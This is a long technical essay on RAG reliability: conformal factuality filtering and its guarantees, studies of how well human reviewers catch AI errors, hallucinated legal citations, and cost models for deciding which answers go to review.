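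Exchangeability holds if the calibration questions are a random sample of the questions users ask and nothing about the system changes afterwards. A new group of users, a new language model or a revised set of documents can break it. *IntroConformal* (2026), which applies a related method to models that describe images, warns that even an update to the same model requires recalibration.

### Faithfulness or truth?

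Mohri and Hashimoto's proof works with any definition of "factual", including the verdict of an automatic fact-checker, so the guarantee covers whatever the calibration labels record. They labeled claims by checking them with Google, so their guarantee concerned truth, as far as a search could establish it.

In RAG, the obvious way to label a claim is by whether the source supports it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, instructing GPT-5-nano to reject any claim that the reference text did not support well. With such labels, conformal filtering guarantees faithfulness to the source, so a dose copied from an outdated leaflet counts as factual.

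A guarantee of truth has to allow for errors in the sources as well. Let U be the event that a filtered answer contains a claim its sources don't support. Let S be the event that it contains a claim that its sources do support but that is false because they are wrong. Any false claim in the answer is of one kind or the other, so

P(a retained claim is false) ≤ P(U or S) ≤ P(U) + P(S) ≤ α + σ,

where σ is an upper limit on P(S). If α is 10% and σ is 4%, up to 14% of answers may contain a false claim, and the promise falls from 90% to 86%.

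The actual error rate may be lower, because both errors can occur in the same answer and some unsupported claims are true. Calibration against the documents does not measure σ, so someone has to estimate it by checking a sample of answers against sources other than the system's own documents. Because σ is a share of answers, not of claims, it could be as high as 4% if 1% of supported claims are false and each answer keeps four claims.

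An operator could avoid the extra term by labeling the calibration claims as true or false. But a detector that compares claims with documents gives high scores to claims copied from an outdated leaflet. In the example with 99 questions, the threshold leaves a false claim in nine calibration answers. If bad sources put a top-scoring false claim in four of the 99 answers, only five others can still contain an ordinary hallucination after filtering, so the threshold has to rise. If ten of the answers contain such a top-scoring claim, the threshold rises to those claims' scores and the filter removes nearly everything.

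Mistakes in the calibration labels also matter, and their effect depends on whether they are random. *IntroConformal* tested random mistakes by flipping 15% of its calibration labels. The filter became much stricter because some high-scoring true claims were now labeled false. It removed every claim from 77% of responses, up from 25%, while the average share of false claims per response fell from 5.4% to less than 0.1%.

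A consistent mistake in the labels can instead make the filter too lenient. Suppose the labels come from an LLM judge that always accepts "5 mg" for adults with kidney disease. The calibration data won't show this error, so the filter will let it through however often it occurs. The guarantee still holds, but only by the judge's standard. In Chen and colleagues' check on 200 claims, GPT-5-nano agreed with each of two graduate students about 77% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. So GPT-5-nano was about as good a labeler as either student, but labelers who disagree this often about which claims are correct can also disagree about what a 90% guarantee means.

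### When live answers differ from the calibration answers

Chen and colleagues (not the team behind TRIVIA+) tested conformal filtering on biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions. They assumed that the retriever always supplies enough text to answer the question, so their results exclude errors caused by missing evidence.

One test filtered answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using thresholds calibrated on the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labeled. The share of answers with only supported claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and it fell most on the mathematics problems. Some entailment scorers still met the target, but they kept far fewer supported claims and did not continue to meet it with other models.

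The test probably changed the labeling standard as well as the model, which may explain part of the shortfall. People had labeled the GPT-4 claims with the help of Google, while GPT-5-nano usually did the labeling in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Operators can guard against both changes by calibrating on answers from the model they use and labeling those answers by the standard the guarantee is supposed to meet.

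Chen and colleagues also tested answers in which false claims were more common than during calibration. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the factual claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods, which they call "distractors". They used GPT-5-nano to generate the distractors and kept only those that it also classified as something a language model might produce. One prompt includes the example of changing "Canberra is the capital of Australia" to "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The share of answers with only factual claims dropped sharply as the share of distractors rose.

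The distractors here were claims in the *answer*, whereas in other research on RAG the term usually means a misleading document. The reference text still contained the right information, so the test measured whether the scorers could recognize claims that the source did not support, but not what happens when the source itself is wrong.

The drop is sharp because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as false. Suppose each answer has 20 claims, two of which are distractors, and each distractor has a 20% chance of scoring above the threshold. At least one distractor then remains in 1 − 0.8² = 36% of answers, before counting any of the model's own mistakes.

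Chen and colleagues also tried adding distractors to the calibration answers to prepare the filter for them. When distractors made up 25% of the test claims, calibrating with 10% distractors left factuality far below the target. Calibrating with 25% brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty. The scorers could not reliably tell distractors from correct claims, so the filter could meet the target only by removing both. An operator would also have to know the share of distractors in advance, which is unrealistic for a problem that calibration did not reveal.

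### How much of the answer is left

Empty answers count as factual under the theorem, much as refusals score well on some faithfulness metrics. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the reference always contained enough information to answer the question, so every empty answer failed to help the user. They recommend reporting how many answers are not empty and how many of those are fully factual.

Two studies by the same pair of statisticians do so for more complicated forms of RAG. In September, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested a "multi-hop" system, which searches up to three times and rewrites the query based on what it has found. In October, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested an agentic system. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, alongside GPT-4o-mini in the first and the much newer GPT-6 Luna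 in the second. Each model answered 60 questions from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

The table gives the range over the six combinations of model and dataset in each study.

| | Multi-hop, 90% target | Multi-hop, 95% target | Agentic, 90% target | Agentic, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 20–60% | 4–31% | 34–70% | 11–43% |
| Answers not empty | 32–78% | 10–51% | 51–80% | 17–60% |
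| Non-empty answers with only supported claims | 74–90% | 72–95% | 82–89% | 89–96% |

At the 90% target, the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported was below 90% in all 12 combinations, with a maximum of 89.5%. The target was met only by counting empty answers as supported.

The most extreme case was GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions with a 95% target. In the multi-hop study, 96.4% of its filtered answers counted as fully supported, so it met the target. For 1,000 questions, the published rates work out as follows:

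- 903 users get an empty answer.
- 61 get an answer in which every claim is supported.
- 36 get an answer with at least one unsupported claim.

Under a 95% guarantee, only 63% of non-empty answers are fully supported, so more than a third of the users who get any answer receive an unsupported claim. Rehman and Yeh report 72% instead of 63% because they compute the share separately for each test split and average the results. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 65% to 10%, while support among them improved only from 70% to 72%.

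Filtering worked better in the agentic study. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, filtering at the 95% target raised the share of non-empty answers with only supported claims from 65% to 89%, but left only 17% of answers non-empty. On TriviaQA, the share rose from 85% to 96%, and about half the answers remained non-empty. These results don't show that agentic search is better than multi-hop search, because the studies differed in other ways and neither was designed to compare the two methods.

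Both studies probably overstate how much a well-built filter would have to remove. The detector scored a claim by multiplying its similarity to a passage by that passage's similarity to the query. That score hardly changes when "5 mg" becomes "2.5 mg". Each run also used only 30 calibration questions. At a 95% target, ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the filter used the highest of the 30 thresholds, and one high-scoring unsupported claim in a single answer could raise it enough to remove most other claims. With 99 questions, the filter would use the 95th smallest threshold and could disregard the four highest.

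In Chen and colleagues' tests on biographies, a small entailment model that compared each claim with the whole reference did as well as LLM scorers or better, using less than a hundredth of the computation. Larger LLM scorers were not consistently better than smaller ones.

Filtering can also make a correct answer dangerous. Suppose the system correctly answers, "Adults take 5 mg daily. Adults with kidney disease take 2.5 mg." If the second claim scores 0.78 and the threshold is 0.80, the filter removes it and the user sees only the first. The remaining claim is true and the leaflet supports it, so this counts as a success under the guarantee. For a user with kidney disease, an empty answer would have been safer. An operator could reduce this risk by labeling dose claims and their exceptions as a single unit, so the filter keeps or removes them together.

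### Who the average leaves out

The 90% is an average over questions, so the rate can be much lower for some kinds of question. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are routine, and 5% of their filtered answers contain a false claim. The other 100 are about kidney disease, and 55% of their filtered answers contain one. The total is 45 + 55 = 100 bad answers in 1,000, which is exactly the 10% that the guarantee allows.

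Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that filtered answers were substantially less likely to be factual when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data. They also point out that an exact guarantee for each individual question is impossible without strong assumptions about the data. A method with such a guarantee for every possible question would have to give answers too empty to be useful.

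Statistical methods can guarantee the rate separately for groups chosen in advance, such as medical specialties or types of document. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind, and *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) reports more reliable results for subgroups when the threshold depends on features of the question. The simplest method is to calibrate each group separately. At a 10% error level, a group needs at least nine calibration questions for the formula to give a threshold, and with only nine, the filter has to use the highest threshold among them. Rare groups are therefore the hardest to protect, and groups not defined in advance get no guarantee of their own.

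Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed probability that an answer contains no false claims vary with the question. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering the answer to meet a fixed 90% guarantee removed nearly all of it, while their method kept almost all of it with a lower guarantee of 63%. These probabilities are useful if they are calibrated, meaning that about 70% to 80% of the answers given a probability in that range contain no false claims. But users have to see the number and take it seriously, and 63% is a weak assurance for medical advice.

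The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An operator draws only one set and keeps using the threshold it gives, which may by chance be too low. With 99 calibration questions and a 10% error level, the long-run share of factual answers has a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 questions at a time and tested on another 25. They saw a standard deviation of about nine points, partly because the test sets were so small.

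A stricter kind of guarantee accounts for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative. *IntroConformal* limits the average share of false claims per response, and its limit holds with 90% confidence for the calibration set actually drawn. This requirement raises the limit it can guarantee. With 400 calibration examples and a nominal limit of 10%, the guaranteed limit was 17% after correcting for the many thresholds it tested.

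## How well do human reviewers catch the errors?

A pharmacist who reviews the answer "2.5 mg in kidney disease" may know that the manufacturer has cut the dose to 1 mg, and can look it up if unsure. A detector that checks the answer only against the old leaflet would pass it. The pharmacist is also responsible for what happens to the patient, and so has good reason to check carefully.

In experiments, however, people missed many errors in AI answers even when they had the source. In the experiment closest to RAG review, lay people accepted about a fifth of the wrong answers when they saw passages from the source, and about three fifths when they saw another AI's explanation instead.

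### What a reviewer can add

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking answers drawn from FoodAtlas, a database of facts that software extracted from over 155,000 scientific papers. In the paper's worked example, an answer links pineapple to heart disease because the database lists ozone as a component of pineapple. A detector would find support for this answer in the database. But a food scientist knows that ozone is used in food processing and rarely occurs naturally in food, so she opens the source and reads that the pineapple was "treated with ozone".

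Six people with food-science experience tried the tool. Their own knowledge helped them recognize gaps in the database and a possible extraction error, but they couldn't verify information missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. Similarly, a pharmacist who hasn't heard of the 1 mg dose is no more likely than the detector to catch the error, unless they routinely check for a newer leaflet.

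Human review can work well when the reviewer has good independent information. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something missing. A pharmacist would probably catch an incorrect "5 mg in kidney disease" more often than they would notice that an answer about adults never mentions kidney disease.

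### Checking an answer against its source

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 lay people check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation from a language model.

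The error rates below follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| What reviewers saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 26% | 9% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 19% | 16% | 4.2 |
| AI explanation | 25 | 60% | 2% | 4.2 |

The third group missed more than twice as many errors as the first but felt just as confident. The team excluded articles on which a participant had hardly opened the supporting material, so these results come from people who did look at it.

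Overall accuracy shows little of this. It was 86%, 83% and 81% for the three groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and each group's error rates had stayed the same, the group with the AI explanation would have scored highest, at 95%, compared with 90% for the group with the full article.

This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The experiment probably overstates how much harm a real detector's explanation would do. Participants read that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. A detector that really checked the answers would flag many of the wrong ones, and a reviewer who followed it would catch those.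 The experiment is better evidence of what happens when a detector wrongly passes an answer and explains why, which is when a human reviewer is most needed.

The wrong answers were also fairly obvious. For example, one placed a Scottish study in Canada. Reviewers would probably find it harder to notice a dose applied to the wrong group of patients.

Other evidence supports showing people the source. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. It also found that inconsistencies within an explanation affect whether people rely on an answer, though this cue is useful only if the model contradicts itself.

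### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people who check an AI's answers on subjects they don't know well are affected by confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. The questions covered surgery or medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its actual accuracy was 75%.

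In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, chatted with GPT-3.5 about them and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by accepting the model's original answers. The model's original answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, and 72 of the 192 people got that question right. In 20 of those cases, the model had given the right answer during the chat. In 40, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both.

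Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, though their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. The chance to earn a bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

The second study gave people web access and much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

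| Group | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer, own research | 106 in both AI groups | 74% |
| AI answer, research with guidance | | 73% |
| Own research only | 10 | 73% |

The guidance didn't help. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, which may be why. More worryingly, people were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Offering the later participants a $15 bonus per correct answer did not remove this effect.

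Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Someone checking "Adults take 5 mg daily, including adults with kidney disease" might find "5 mg daily for adults" and stop without checking the claim about kidney disease. Another possibility is that the questions that misled GPT-4 were also hard to research. The ten people who worked without AI were too few to separate these explanations. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored lower than almost everyone.

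### Do experts do better?

Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but the clearest evidence comes from medical images rather than text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

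| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This is *anchoring*, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own judgment towards it. *Black Box Warning* cites a similar result for heart recordings, in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

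Reviewers can check an answer against a specific sentence in a document, which they can't do with an image. A pharmacist with the leaflet open may therefore resist a wrong suggestion better than a radiologist, but this is a guess because neither experiment tested it.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always edited those they did use. This suggests that they read the drafts, but the number of edits does not show how many errors they missed.

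### Trust is a poor measure of checking

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US users, of whom 947 said they checked AI answers some of the time, 14 always and 39 never. About 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy.

The same team's experiment gives less reason for confidence, because people rated wrong answers almost as highly as right ones. Each of the 5,151 participants studied a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. The answer was about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol. The wrong version of the drug answer gave the starting dose as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Across all topics, the average rating was 3.78 for right answers and 3.63 for wrong ones.

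Marking an answer as high confidence instead of low confidence changed its rating by about 0.15 points, about as much as whether the answer was right. Participants saw only a screenshot, without a source to open, so the study tested how answers look to people rather than how well people check them. It suggests that lay people will catch very few errors when they read an answer without its source.

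Researchers' stated trust is just as hard to interpret. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people, mostly software engineering students and researchers, to try a RAG tool for literature reviews for about 15 minutes. The tool requires a person's approval at three points, but one confirmation is enough at each. Afterwards, 22 people (35%) reported high trust in its summaries without additional checking, 22 were neutral and 19 reported low trust.

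The study didn't test whether any of them would catch an error. "Additional" checking could also mean checking beyond the three required approvals, which would make high trust more reasonable. People who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust it more, though the correlation was weak. Those with the most to gain from skipping a check may therefore be the most willing to skip it.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

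At least a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong in the experiments by Irons, Recchia and Dratsch and their colleagues. A working RAG system may produce far fewer errors, but reviewers will probably miss a larger share of those errors, because attention drifts when nearly every answer is correct. *Black Box Warning* quotes aviation researchers who argued that automated cues make people less likely to work at finding other information.

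Even a reviewer who never tires has a reason to miss more. If 95% of answers are right, a doubtful-looking answer is still probably right, and someone who wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible should usually accept it. Signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability from its threshold, can show how large this effect might be. The threshold that gives the most correct verdicts is

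c = ln((1 − π)/π) / d′,

where π is the share of wrong answers and d′ is the reviewer's sensitivity. For the lay people with the full article, d′ was about 1.97. At that sensitivity, the ideal threshold leads a reviewer to miss 29% of errors when 30% of answers are wrong, close to the 26% that these people actually missed. When 5% of answers are wrong, the same reviewer would miss 70%, and when 1% are wrong, 91%.

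This result is calculated rather than observed, and real reviewers may adjust less than the formula suggests. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a miss rate measured on a test full of errors will hold in ordinary use. Rewarding reviewers for overall accuracy also encourages them to accept nearly everything, so the operator should tell them in the instructions how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm.

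### Invented citations in court

Lawyers continue to file briefs that cite cases an AI made up, even though they are responsible for what they file and a case is easy to look up. In the best-known example, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over cases that ChatGPT had invented (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

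Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about hallucinated material in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Many of these cases provide no evidence about professional review, because the person filing had no lawyer. In June, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported that about 60% of 1,058 US cases involved self-represented people and 40% involved attorneys.

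That still leaves hundreds of cases in which a lawyer's check failed or never happened. Some of these lawyers had used legal tools such as LexisNexis and CoCounsel. The problem also extends beyond lawyers. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI in one Georgia case, in which the state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

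The database can't show how often lawyers' checks fail, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text that a lawyer checked properly. It includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it. Invented cases are easier to notice than subtle misdescriptions of real ones, so the database probably undercounts subtle errors the most. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

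The recent trend is also uncertain. The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin largely credits to better AI. But Charlotin adds some cases late, so the counts for the latest quarters may still grow. If the quarterly counts go by the date of the decision, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026, yet Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported only 712 at the end of December 2025.

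Even an independent source can briefly contain the same mistake. The New York judge attached one of the invented opinions to the 2023 ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, copied in the opinion's text, with links to other invented cases, and took a few days to remove it.

### Ways to arrange the review

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw three paragraphs worked 28% faster than people who saw the full article, and caught at least as many errors. However, they rejected more correct answers. They also seemed to do slightly worse on answers that combined several facts, though this difference could be due to chance. Software chose the paragraphs for their similarity to the answer, which can leave out an exception that proves the answer wrong. It therefore seems best to show reviewers the passage first and keep the full document one click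 away.

That comparison varied the evidence but not the size of the answer, and none of the experiments above tested whether people do better when they review one claim at a time. Checking claims separately should make it harder to skim past a detail, but splitting an answer can separate a dose from its exception, for people as well as detectors.

Before designing their tool, Lee and colleagues had five people check answers from a system with deliberately added errors. The participants tended to read the answer first and then search for evidence that matched it. One skipped the check when the answer was as expected. The finished tool therefore shows a summary of the evidence first, and the user must tick a box to confirm having reviewed it before the answer appears. The six people who tried this version inspected the evidence first, but there was no comparison group to show whether they caught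 more errors.

In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Islam and colleagues, measures that forced people to think before accepting AI advice reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less. The TREC assessors also agreed with GPT-4o far more often when they could see its grade first. Together, these results make a fairly good case for hiding the detector's verdict until reviewers have recorded their own. But reviewers then can't use the detector's highlights to find the doubtful part quickly. A compromise is to highlight the sentence to check without showing whether the detector passed it, although the highlight itself may make reviewers suspicious.

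Suppose two reviewers each miss 26% of errors and wrongly reject 9% of right answers, like the lay people with the full article. If their mistakes were independent, only 7% of errors would get past both, but 17% of right answers would be rejected by at least one. In practice the gain will be smaller, because some sentences mislead everyone, as the annotators' shared mistakes on TRIVIA+ suggest. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, for the same reason that neither should see the detector's.

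**Planted test errors.** Adding known errors to the queue makes errors more common and lets the operator check whether reviewers are still paying attention. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the operator adds 200 planted errors. The tireless reviewer in the calculation above, using the ideal threshold for the new mix, would miss 38% of the real errors instead of 70%. The reviewer would also have to read 200 more answers and would wrongly reject about 46 sound ones instead of six.

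None of the studies above tested this in practice. Planted errors need to resemble the system's own mistakes, since reviewers could otherwise learn to spot the planted ones and still miss the rest. The operator must also make sure no planted answer reaches a user.

**Inspection in stages.** Lee and colleagues separate three possible errors: the answer may not match the retrieved evidence, the system may have retrieved the wrong evidence, or the evidence may be false. Their tool lets the user check for each in turn, correct the retrieval and generate a new answer. In the pineapple example, the food scientist also finds that the system searched for "pulmonary heart disease" when the question was about heart disease in general. Comparing the answer with the evidence would not reveal this error.

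The evidence for this approach is qualitative and comes from the same six users. It does divide the work sensibly, because software confirms that a cited document exists and contains the quoted words, and the reviewer spends the time judging whether it is the right document. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more effort where an error would do the most damage, for example by making the reviewer open the source and confirm a specific claim. For a dosing answer, the reviewer might have to enter the leaflet's date and the dose for each group of patients before approving it, which is much harder to do without reading the leaflet than ticking a box.

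## Which answers should go to a human reviewer?

Human review costs money, and reviewers miss some of the errors they see. A review is worthwhile only if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. That depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the answer is wrong
- c, the chance that the reviewer catches the error if there is one
- H, the harm the error would do
- K, the cost of the review

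Releasing the answer without review causes an expected harm of pH. With a review, the expected cost is p(1 − c)H + K, because only the errors that the reviewer misses reach the user. Reviewing is therefore cheaper when

p × c × H > K, or p > K / (c × H).

Suppose a review costs $15 and catches 70% of errors. If an error does $200 of harm, an answer is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 15 / (0.7 × 200), or about 11%. If an error does $2,000 of harm, the threshold is about 1.1%.

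The older LLM judge tested on TRIVIA+ can supply the chance of error. When 5% of all answers are unfaithful, so are 13% of the answers it flags and 1.3% of those it passes. For 1,000 answers, that gives:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 316 | 684 |
| Unfaithful answers | 41 | 9 |
| Cost of reviewing them all | $4,740 | $10,260 |
| Harm prevented at $200 per error | $5,740 | $1,260 |
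| Harm prevented at $2,000 per error | $57,400 | $12,600 |

If each error costs $200, reviewing the flagged answers gains $1,000, while reviewing the passed ones loses $9,000. If each error costs $2,000, both groups are worth reviewing, though reviewers can still use the detector's flags to choose which answers to review first.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it counts every unfaithful answer as harmful, when some are true and others are wrong about something trivial. If only half are harmful, the thresholds double to 21% and 2.1%, and it no longer pays to review flagged answers at $200 or passed answers at $2,000.

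The 70% catch rate may also be too high for the passed answers, because reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. If 1.3% of answers are wrong and reviewers adjust as signal detection theory predicts, they would catch only about 11% of the errors. The threshold for review at $2,000 per error would then rise to about 7%, so reviewing the passed answers would waste money. An operator who still wants people to review them has to give reviewers a reason to stay alert, such as planted errors or instructions that stress how much a missed error costs.

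Reviewers also reject some sound answers, but this usually matters less. If they reject 9% of sound answers and each rejection costs $20, that adds less than $2 to the average cost of a review.

### When reviewers are scarce

Many teams have a fixed number of reviewers, so they need to know which answers to review first. They can use the same quantities to rank answers by p × c × H / K, then review from the highest down until time runs out.

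Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar formula in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, using 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room for 144 reviews. One queue ranked answers by their estimated risk of being wrong. The other multiplied that risk by the impact of the error and by how easily someone could correct it from the available evidence. Both queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers, but the risk-only queue contained about 43 errors that software could correct from the evidence, while the other contained about 102.

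This result is better by the formula's measure than it is for users. The queue prioritized answers with wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, and included none of the answers that applied a claim beyond its proper scope. Weighted by severity, the errors it left unreviewed were worse than those left by the risk-only queue. The leaflet answer that gives the standard dose to adults with kidney disease is a scope error, so this queue would probably have left it out.

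Park and colleagues used constructed errors and no human reviewers, and gave credit only for automatic corrections. But a pharmacist who can't immediately correct an answer can still stop it from reaching the patient. So for deciding what to release, c should be the chance that the reviewer catches the error, whether or not they can fix it.

A long queue also makes each review more expensive, because users have to wait. Suppose a reviewer finishes four answers an hour and each hour of waiting costs $4. An answer that joins nine others is finished after 2.5 hours, which adds $10 to the $15 review. At $200 per error, the error rate needed to justify review rises from 11% to 18%. The flagged answers no longer qualify, because only 13% of them are wrong.

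*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for when answers queue for expert review. The system should send an answer to an expert when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of delaying everyone behind it in the queue. The threshold therefore changes with queue length.

Their system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, which is difficult because it only learns whether an answer was right if an expert reviews it. If the first three reviewed answers at some confidence level all happen to be right, a system that relies on the plain average will treat such answers as always right and stop sending them for review, so it will never get the evidence needed to correct the error. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of the accuracy, which keeps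 answers going to the experts until there is enough evidence to stop. They assume that the experts are always right, so their results don't show what to do when reviewers make mistakes.

### Signals that an answer may be wrong

The operator still has to estimate the chance of error for each answer. Several signals can help:

| Signal | What it predicts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low detector confidence | A higher chance that the detector's verdict is wrong | Confident mistakes and false sources |
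| Disagreement between detectors | At least one wrong verdict | Mistakes that the detectors share |
| Insufficient or conflicting context | Guesses, filled gaps and reliance on the wrong document | A single outdated document that seems to answer the question |
| Failed quotation match | An invented or altered quotation | A genuine quotation that misleads |
| Unusual question | A case where the measured error rates may not hold | Errors on common questions |
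| Severe consequences | Nothing about the chance of error, but greater harm if there is one | Harm that nobody anticipated |

Some of these signals don't need a person straight away. If a quotation doesn't appear in the cited document, software can block the answer and have the model try again. If the context is insufficient, the system can search again or report that it lacks the information to answer. A reviewer's time is better spent on conflicts between two documents, because someone has to decide which one applies.

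Answers to unusual questions deserve a reviewer's attention because an overall error rate may not apply to them. *Return or Revise?* (2026), a study of when a RAG system should revise its answers, warns that a policy that is accurate on average can still fail systematically where the sources have poor coverage. It recommends checking that coverage and escalating to people. *RAGOps* (2025), which covers the operation of RAG systems, similarly suggests involving people for edge cases and critical information, and when the system is uncertain or its top results are closely ranked.

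### How much detector confidence helps

A system that releases only the answers it is confident about makes fewer mistakes but leaves more answers for people to review. The share of answers it releases without review is its *coverage*, and the error rate among those answers is its *selective risk*. Lowering coverage usually lowers selective risk, and how quickly the risk falls determines how many answers people must review to reach a given error rate.

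Do Rosario and Atef compared the small checker Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Jev returns the probability that a claim is supported, so a value near 0 or 1 means high confidence. The table shows the results when Jev is used only for the claims where its confidence is highest.

| Claims that Jev decides | Miss rate among them | Passed claims that are supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.2% | 84.1% |
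| 82.8% | 18.7% | 87.4% |
| 55.8% | 10.7% | 91.3% |
| 35.2% | 2.1% | 97.1% |

Accepting only the most confident 35% of verdicts cut the miss rate from 23.2% to 2.1%, but the lower figure covers only the claims that Jev still decided. The published rates imply that Jev missed two of about 95 unsupported claims in that group, so the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. The study also used the same claims to compare the thresholds, which tends to overstate how well the best one performs.

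The remaining 65%, or about 321 claims, still needed a person to judge them. They included 44 of Jev's 46 misses, but also many claims that Jev had judged correctly. Reviewing them at $15 each would cost about $4,800, or $109 for each of the 44 misses.

Jev's probability was better at separating supported claims from unsupported ones than at identifying Jev's own mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.87 for the first task and 0.72 for the second. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random pair, one from each group, in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Some of Jev's most confident verdicts were wrong, including ten with a reported probability of 0% or 100%.

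Astra can't be used in the same way because OpenAI's interface does not provide Astra's probabilities. An operator could prompt it for a confidence rating, but Do Rosario and Atef did not treat such ratings as equivalent to measured probabilities.

### Escalating to a stronger model

Do Rosario and Atef also used their recorded verdicts to simulate a *cascade*, in which Jev decides the claims where its confidence meets a threshold and sends the rest to Astra. They chose the threshold for each claim using other claims, so that tuning and testing on the same data would not inflate the results.

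| | Balanced accuracy | Miss rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade, 30% sent to Astra | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| 31% sent to Astra at random | 73.4% | not reported | $2.81 |
| Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

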